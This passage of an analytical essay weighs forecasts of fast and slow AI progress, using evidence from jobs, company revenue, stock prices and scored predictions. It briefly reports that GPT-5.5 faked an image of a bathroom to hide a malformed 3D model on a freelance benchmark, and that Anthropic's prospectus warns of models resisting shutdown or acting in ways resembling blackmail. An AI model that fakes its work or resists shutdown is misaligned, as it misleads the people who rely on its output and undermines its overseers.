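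Narayanan also presented new measurements of reliability. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at everything, which would make it nearly useless for automation. Ordinary benchmark scores don't distinguish between the two. He thinks an agent can't yet be general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work all at once.

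The argument that AI will spread slowly doesn't cover deliberate harm. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but worries more about AI's dangers. They explained that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case that the danger is limited depends on defenders keeping up. AI could therefore change society quickly through cyberattacks or biological weapons, even if offices adopted it slowly.

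### Evidence from software jobs

Software engineering is the best early test of their view, because coding is where AI is most capable and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the job as a sandwich in which engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver software for which they are accountable. AI has compressed the middle layer, which Narayanan estimates was perhaps a third of the original work.

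Even if that third took no time, engineers could produce only 1.5 times as much as before. The evidence fits this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, that covered 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. If AI made the middle layer eight times faster and left the rest alone, output would rise by about 41%, which is roughly in line with the 30% increase.

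These results favour the slow view, but they don't show that the 30% is a permanent limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can take over a decision, that decision no longer gives firms a competitive advantage, and people move on to harder ones. This is a reason to expect that firms will always have something left to decide, but not that deciding will always occupy as many people as it does now.

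Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on jobs is mixed. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that announce mass layoffs to state whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff counts don't measure. A study by Federal Reserve economists is more informative because it compares the number of software engineers with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. The number is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than the estimate. Employment has not collapsed so far, but the effect is already substantial for an occupation in which adaptation has hardly begun, according to Narayanan.

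### Evidence from firms and revenue

According to the joint statement, both groups expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, so slow adoption in 2026 isn't evidence against *AI 2027*, though it is evidence against proponents who expect present systems to transform the economy within a year or two.

The economy as a whole still looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This supports the view that AI will change society slowly, although large changes in a few occupations might not show up in such broad figures.

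Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. It found that 21% had already made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The gap favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that expectations ran well ahead of results. But it is weak evidence about the speed of adoption, because a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone.

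Revenue at the AI companies gives the best support for the fast view. Todd's estimates, given earlier, have it more than tripling every year since 2024. The AI Futures Project suggests that what users will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. Revenue also rises when existing customers use AI more heavily, which a count of users would miss. Its growth therefore weakens the objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised in 2025, that many people had tried AI but few used it intensively, though it doesn't reveal how much of the money came from heavier use and how much from new customers. (Some critics think the revenue reflects a bubble, a charge that needs separate treatment.)

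Even revenue that grows this fast can be small relative to the whole economy. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies together earned $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US annual output. If that total tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach $900 billion, or about 3%. With spending that high, it would be hard to argue that firms had barely begun to use AI, but the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades could still lie ahead.

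## The charge of hype and whether it is fair to proponents

Many critics answer forecasts of imminent AGI, and the revenue that seems to support them, with the word "hype". They may mean any of three things:

- The claim is exaggerated.
- The speaker makes it for gain.
- The claim steers investment and policy, whether or not it is true.

To show that a claim is exaggerated, a critic only has to compare it with the facts, not explain why someone made it. In November 2025 the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency said that generative AI was contributing half of US economic growth. In *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*, Marcus cites a Washington Post report that contradicts this claim.

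To show that someone spoke for gain, a critic needs evidence about the speaker, such as a forecast that changes whenever the speaker's interests do. A claim influenced investors or officials if they would have acted differently had they never heard it, which can be the case even when the claim is true.

Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but trial data show whether it does. Likewise, critics who show that Sam Altman gains from talk of AGI give a good reason to check his claims, but they still have to check them.

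Critics often switch between meanings of "hype". Marcus's title calls generative AI a scam, which implies deceit, but in the essay he writes that he doesn't know it was "literally a scam". His complaint is that the people selling it presented it as if it were AGI.

### Promises with no fixed date

The most developed argument about influence is in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can check that promise now, so it keeps attracting attention and money.

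He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and how it would make money. A vague promise attracts investors with different hopes, and a company can revise it without admitting failure. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a test that includes no measure of cognitive ability.

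He argues that the promise of AGI shapes both investment and government policy. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest round ever for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as an explicit purpose. Talk of an arms race with China helped to justify Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed. In his view, warnings of extinction also help the companies, because they make them look like responsible guardians and distract from present harms such as bias and energy use.

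The paper shows that companies cited AGI when raising money, but not how much they would have raised without it. OpenAI's investors were also buying a share of ChatGPT, which already had paying customers. Belsunces Gonçalves first describes AGI's feasibility as controversial, but later treats the question as settled, calling AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". This denies premise 4 and needs evidence about AI, which an analysis of executives' statements can't provide.

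His theory also fits almost anything an executive might say about AGI, so it is hard to think of a statement that would count against it. He counts both promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe as deep hype. When Altman says the world will mostly go on as before after AGI, Belsunces Gonçalves treats this too as ambiguity that serves investors.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna focus more on present products. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that talk of thinking machines helps employers replace people with inferior substitutes. They see those who promise paradise and those who warn of extinction as fundamentally alike, since both present AI as immensely powerful and inevitable.

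Much of this could be true even if AGI were close. An employer can cut staff too early because of an exaggerated sales pitch, regardless of what models can do three years later. The book's view of chatbots is a weaker objection to the growth argument, because METR counts the tasks a model completes and makes no claim about understanding. Calling an LLM a machine for producing synthetic text may be accurate, but that description would not have led anyone to expect the Riemann proof.

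### Did warnings help the companies?

Marcus makes a different argument about people who fear AI, whom he and others call "doomers". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), he argued that they had strengthened the companies they wanted to restrain, because announcing that AGI was imminent gave those companies free publicity. In his account, investors made the companies rich on an unkept promise, and officials came to believe that LLMs were critical to national survival.

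Marcus's example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. As he tells it, Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected those conditions and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus also fears people will ignore warnings when real AGI arrives.

He doesn't accuse the doomers of lying or seeking money, and describes their intentions as mostly good. He shares their wish to prepare, and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be much time.

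There is some evidence for the influence Marcus describes. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known doomer, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously. The link to the Pentagon is more speculative, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, so the Pentagon may simply have wanted the model for what it could already do.

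Even if Marcus is right about the effects, whether the doomers should have kept quiet depends on whether their warnings were true, since a true warning may still be worth giving despite bad side effects. Marcus thinks their timelines were badly wrong, so this part of his case rests on premises 2 to 4.

### Checking the financial case

On 13 November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the finances of generative AI were falling apart. He reasoned that AI companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead, and competition drives prices down while training gets more expensive. He said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic.

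Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing supports Marcus on that point. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million between July and September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Marcus adds that Elon Musk heavily subsidised the profitable quarter, but gives no figure.

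The loss has two main causes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic bought computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and it recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, which shows real pressure on prices, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

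Critics could also easily misuse the net loss Anthropic reported in the filing, $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Of that, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose along with the company's valuation. Marcus doesn't cite this loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), calls the company profitable because its cash flow in the first half was $3.9 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the same half, partly because operating results count pay in shares as a cost and cash flow doesn't.

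Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. It has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest quarter's rate. About $378 billion more falls due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise about 70% from its present level and stay there just to cover these contracts. That is modest compared with Anthropic's recent growth, but the company would be in serious trouble if its sales stopped growing.

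OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it is not publicly traded. It lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *'GenAI Doesn't Work'*. If that is roughly right, Marcus's point about profits applies more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

Marcus also cites share prices, which he says "sure look like a bubble popping", including a 29% fall in Nvidia's over six months. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before, after he apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and the board opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that the shares fell more than 14% early that day, to $148.80. That is 28% below their high of about $207 earlier in the autumn, so much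 of the fall Marcus cites happened within weeks.

Marcus mentions what he calls the "Huang Affair", but treats it as the trigger for a wider collapse. On the morning of the resignation, shares in two of Nvidia's competitors rose, AMD by about 3% and Broadcom by up to 6%, as International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* reports. Investors who had given up on AI are unlikely to have bought shares in other AI chipmakers.

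The scandal doesn't explain everything, because AI shares had already sold off globally in October, well before Huang resigned. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (Arizona Daily Star, 2026) attributes the sell-off to doubts about debt-funded spending on data centres. Some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

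Marcus wrote that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion but would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Five days later, the company sold its shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. The next day the shares opened 34% higher, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). If falling prices are evidence that a bubble is bursting, this rise is evidence that it isn't, although prices would also rise in a bubble that had not yet burst.

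A crash would undermine premise 2, although we would learn much less from it about premise 4. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still changed the economy.

### Executives with something to sell

The charge of hype fits some executives well. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and three months later the company raised its $40 billion with AGI as a stated goal. Altman's later remark about a better architecture than the transformer makes his claim look overconfident, and OpenAI stood to gain from the claim. Together, these facts give some support to all three meanings of hype.

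He has also changed his public position on caution. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he and Marcus together urged politicians to consider regulation, but by May 2025 he had abandoned his calls for caution, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). The change suits his company, which lends some support to a charge of self-interest, though he may have changed his mind honestly.

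The timing of the funding round is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI raises money so often that almost any statement by Altman comes shortly before a round. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting AGI dates "often reflect funding cycles", but he doesn't compare forecasts made near funding rounds with forecasts made at other times.

His own examples also don't show what he calls an "ever-receding technological horizon". Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Fourteen years later, in June 2025, his fellow cofounder Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030, about two years after Legg's date.

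Altman doesn't always talk the market up, either. In August 2025 he told reporters that "when bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). An executive who cared only about his company's valuation would probably have avoided the subject.

### METR and the independent forecasters

The charge of self-interest fits METR badly, since it takes no payment from AI companies and has itself published many of the objections to its chart. The AI Futures Project paid two of its critics and moved its forecast back after addressing their points. That forecast also isn't deep hype in Belsunces Gonçalves's sense, because it gives dates that anyone can check.

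That doesn't clear either group of exaggeration. Marcus and Davis's complaint that METR's blog and tweets left out the qualifications in its paper is fair regardless of motive. Investors may also use METR's chart to justify spending, but calling an accurate measurement hype for that reason doesn't accuse anyone of exaggerating.

Forecasters who work outside the AI labs can still gain readers, donations and influence from an alarming prediction. Skeptics have similar incentives. Zitron opens *Revenge of The Business Idiot* by advertising a newsletter at $70 a year, including a series on how the AI bubble will burst. Marcus's October 2026 essay, *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, promises two "even more ominous" signs and then stops at a paywall. These incentives don't make the skeptics' arguments wrong, and proponents' arguments should be judged by the same standard.

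### Are warnings a form of marketing?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI safer. It would be odd for a company to ask for this if it were hyping its product. A common reply is that the warnings are themselves hype, because they suggest the product is powerful enough to end the world and therefore worth a lot of money.

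If Anthropic uses fear to attract investors, it should have stressed the danger most when it was selling shares. Its prospectus does warn that its models might resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", but companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so these warnings are weak evidence. The tone is better evidence. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". That counts against the charge, though Anthropic may also be adjusting its message to its audience.

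Warnings can also cost a company money in court. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and years of public warnings from a company's chief executive make it easier to prove that the company knew of the danger.

The better evidence for the cynical view is that Anthropic has committed itself to little. Mowshowitz reads it as willing to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue this. Calling for everyone to slow down does Anthropic little harm as long as nobody does. But someone who sincerely feared less careful rivals would set the same condition, so this doesn't settle whether Amodei means what he says.

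On the day of the listing he went further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising that Anthropic will pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary", and will not bend to business pressure. This time he attached no condition about rivals. The marketing theory will be much harder to defend if Anthropic holds back a valuable model while competitors release theirs, but the critics will have a strong case if it never does.

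The charge of hype doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell also warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. A warning could also help sales and still be correct.

### Misdescriptions of proponents

Some skeptics describe proponents so carelessly that their criticism does not apply to them. Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' way of thinking is "closer to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction" than to research. Mock adds that Yudkowsky delivered some of his predictions in that form.

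Yudkowsky did write a long Harry Potter story, but it is mainly about scientific reasoning and isn't erotic. He has made his case about AI in essays and in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The joke also doesn't fit METR or most others who think AGI may be near.

Mock's more serious point is that doomers treat political leaders as game pieces who will respond sensibly to good arguments, and that they failed to foresee what officials like Hegseth would do once those officials believed the technology was decisive. That may be true of some campaigners, but it doesn't describe *AI 2027* well, because espionage and rivalry between governments drive much of its plot.

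Belsunces Gonçalves makes a similar mistake about politics. He describes cyberlibertarians as free-market fundamentalists who see democratic government as an obstacle, and he applies the label to Hinton, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yet he cites Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, whose title includes "We Need to Shut it All Down", and shutting down AI would require enormous government intervention. Hinton has repeatedly called for regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves is attacking a straw man, a weaker position than the one his opponents hold. His description does fit Marc Andreessen, the investor who wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", but Andreessen's aims are the opposite of Yudkowsky's.

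The paper also gets the order of events wrong. It says an open letter calling for a pause in training came six days after Altman testified at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, but the letter had appeared on 22 March, almost eight weeks before the hearing.

Zitron calls the executives who buy AI "Business Idiots" and says they love LLMs because LLMs never refuse a request and imitate work much as managers do. He admits he sounds "a little churlish" towards people who get something out of the technology. His description of executives may fit a manager who dismisses engineers after seeing a prototype, but it can't explain why professional programmers, who have to live with the results, use coding agents so heavily.

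## How the predictions of both sides have turned out

Anyone can check a dated prediction, whatever its author stood to gain from it, but a selective choice of predictions can make either side look absurd. A list of Elon Musk's forecasts would do this to proponents, and a list of feats that critics once thought impossible for machines would do it to skeptics. Tournaments and surveys deserve the most weight because their organisers write the questions in advance and publish the results for the whole group. Individual forecasts are also worth including if they had a deadline and a test that outsiders can apply, and if whoever collects them includes both successes and failures.

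The same forecaster can be right about benchmarks and wrong about how useful AI will be at work, while their prediction of when AGI will arrive is still untested.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters were the more cautious group about AI, though they weren't skeptics by conviction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that were settled first. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what then happened.

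| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time.

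The strength of this evidence depends on whether the four outcomes count separately. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same advance in LLMs led to all four results, and if they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3.

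Across all the tournament's settled questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated green technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

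Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. A program that predicted no change beat them too, so the result is weak evidence for extending METR's line. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both programs do well on those.

### How proponents did on benchmarks

In June 2022, Scott Alexander made a well-known bet with a reader that within three years an image generator would be able to depict at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He claimed victory after three months, had to withdraw the claim, and won in 2025. His premature claim is a reason to have someone other than the forecaster judge whether a prediction came true.

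A larger test came from the AI Digest, a publication that asked its readers around the start of 2025 to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they leaned heavily towards the proponents.

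| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
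| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too fast on one and too slow on two. Respondents who expected AGI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence about who is right on AGI.

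Proponents sometimes underestimate progress as well. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of being below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks then in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

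By November GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, close to the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her revised guess. At the current pace it would be under 50 hours at the end of December. The comparison is rough, because METR had replaced many of its tasks since her forecasts and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure horizons that long. Still, her first forecast seems to have been too low and her revised one too high, as one would expect if she had overreacted to a single noisy result.

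Other proponents' forecasts were too fast from the start. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that grades forecasts about that year, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did. But OpenAI claimed a solution to one such problem in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November, so McLau was less than a year too early, though wrong about which models would do it. In the same collection, Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which it did not. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

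### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario describing how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams sympathises with skeptics, yet writes that it has "held up surprisingly well". Its accuracy is hard to score because it contains dozens of loosely worded claims without probabilities, and readers have to decide for themselves which ones matter. It also became famous partly because it did well, and few people now reread the scenarios from 2021 that went wrong.

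*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it includes numbers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028 if progress stayed at 65%, or in December 2027 if it stayed at 75%. By these estimates, the scenario was clearly too fast, but its main events would come only about a year late.

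These grades call for caution because they are self-assigned and because the most dramatic events in the scenario are still in the future. Those events depend on AI speeding up AI research, so a good grade for 2025 and 2026 is little evidence about whether they will happen. Naam, by contrast, compared the scenario with real work and found that it had overestimated horizons at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. A lag of six months would account for only about a threefold error if the horizon doubled every four months. The rest has to come mainly from the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones.

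### The Remote Labor Index and Marcus's guess

In May 2026, while others were alarmed by METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus said his "strong intuition" was that the model would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index.

The index tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, and include architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with the client directly. Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects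 that pass.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. An early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 14.6% as the model's worst-case score on the full set.

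The leaderboard has no entry for Mythos, so nobody can check Marcus's guess directly. The nearest substitute is Fable 5, a later model from the same company. Its score suggests that he was right about the 20% figure, but doesn't settle whether he was right about "perhaps under 10%".

His guess covered only the level of the score, not the trend. The best score rose more than sixfold in under eight months, partly because of a better setup. At launch each project had a budget of $30, whereas Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The score can't keep doubling for long, since two more doublings would take it to 63% and a third past 100%.

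Two other findings support skeptics who doubt premise 3. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice that. Benchmarks that rely on automatic scoring may therefore overstate what the newest systems can do.

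The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from the index but couldn't. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but on these projects the success rate didn't fall as the time people needed rose. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some digital art that takes people a long time.

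### Revenue and the crash that didn't come

Forecasters of every kind have done badly on revenue. The AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the true figure. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. But many also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

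People who expected a collapse were further off. In Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum members set terms for a crash by the end of 2026. (Marcus is a first name here, and he is not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 that at least two of three things would happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 would be below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's would be below $400 million.
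- Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in some quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned many times those amounts, and Marcus has asked for his money. The odds implied only about a 17% chance of a crash, so losing the bet doesn't prove that Remmelt's estimate was unreasonable. The terms were also so demanding that a fall in AI shares as bad as the dot-com crash might not have met them.

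### Dates for AGI

Executives have the worst record on dates. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a shorter version of this claim "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is much the same forecast with a later date. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no answer.

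Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars were also too early. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none. Other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so he was wrong about the timing and the company more than about whether the technology was possible. But he is an extreme case, and his misses shouldn't count against forecasters who gave later dates. Shane Legg, for example, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and that forecast is still unresolved.

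Skeptics' forecasts about AGI are mostly unresolved too. In April 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. In the comments, its author pointed to the very low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, and said that several more years without a high score would show slow progress. Ten months later, a model scored 77%. One reason for the forecast has therefore failed, but the forecast can still come true. The author had also written that even a perfect score wouldn't amount to AGI, and other arguments in the post, such as AI's small effect on productivity, don't depend on puzzles.

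The best-known bet between the two sides is also undecided. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has bet Marcus that AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, which the two wrote together, lists the tasks. If a panel of judges agrees that AI has met the target, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone who is more than 91% sure of winning.

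The tasks make that level of confidence hard to justify. One is to read a novel and answer questions about it reliably, but three others require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it has to complete at least one of those three. A reader quoted beneath the bet thought completing any of them would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

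Other forecasters favoured Marcus early on. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance. Forecasters on the same site were less skeptical about some of the individual tasks, giving AI a 99% chance of being able to handle the novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of being able to convert arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check.

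Marcus had also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he put the number solved at "approximately zero". If that is right, his forecast for 2025 was correct by a wide margin, but he was judging his own prediction, and no panel has ruled on it. The task most likely to be solved soon is converting proofs, since Claude helped to write 17 million lines of checked mathematics two months after his assessment. That work covered only one proof, so it doesn't yet meet the condition that a system be able to convert any proof a judge might choose.

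### The record in one table

| Claim | Made | Outcome by late November 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 | Benchmarks |
| Alexander: image generators will manage complicated scenes by 2025 | 2022 | Correct | Benchmarks |
| AI Digest respondents: scores on five benchmarks | about January 2025 | Close on two, too high on one, too low on two | Benchmarks |
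| McLau: 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2025 | before 2025 | Wrong; claimed solutions came in late 2026 | Benchmarks |
| Cotra: horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Too low; about 40 hours by November | Benchmarks |
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace, by its authors' grading | Benchmarks, AI research |
| AI Digest respondents: $16 billion in revenue | about January 2025 | Too low; $30.4 billion | Usefulness |
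| Remmelt: about a 17% chance of an AI crash by the end of 2026 | 2025 | No crash | Usefulness |
| Gary Marcus: Mythos under 20% on the Remote Labor Index | May 2026 | Probably correct; a later model scored 15.8% | Usefulness |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Wrong | Date of AGI |
| Brundage: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | about the end of 2024 | Open | Date of AGI |
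| Forum post: no AGI by 2030 | April 2025 | Open | Date of AGI |

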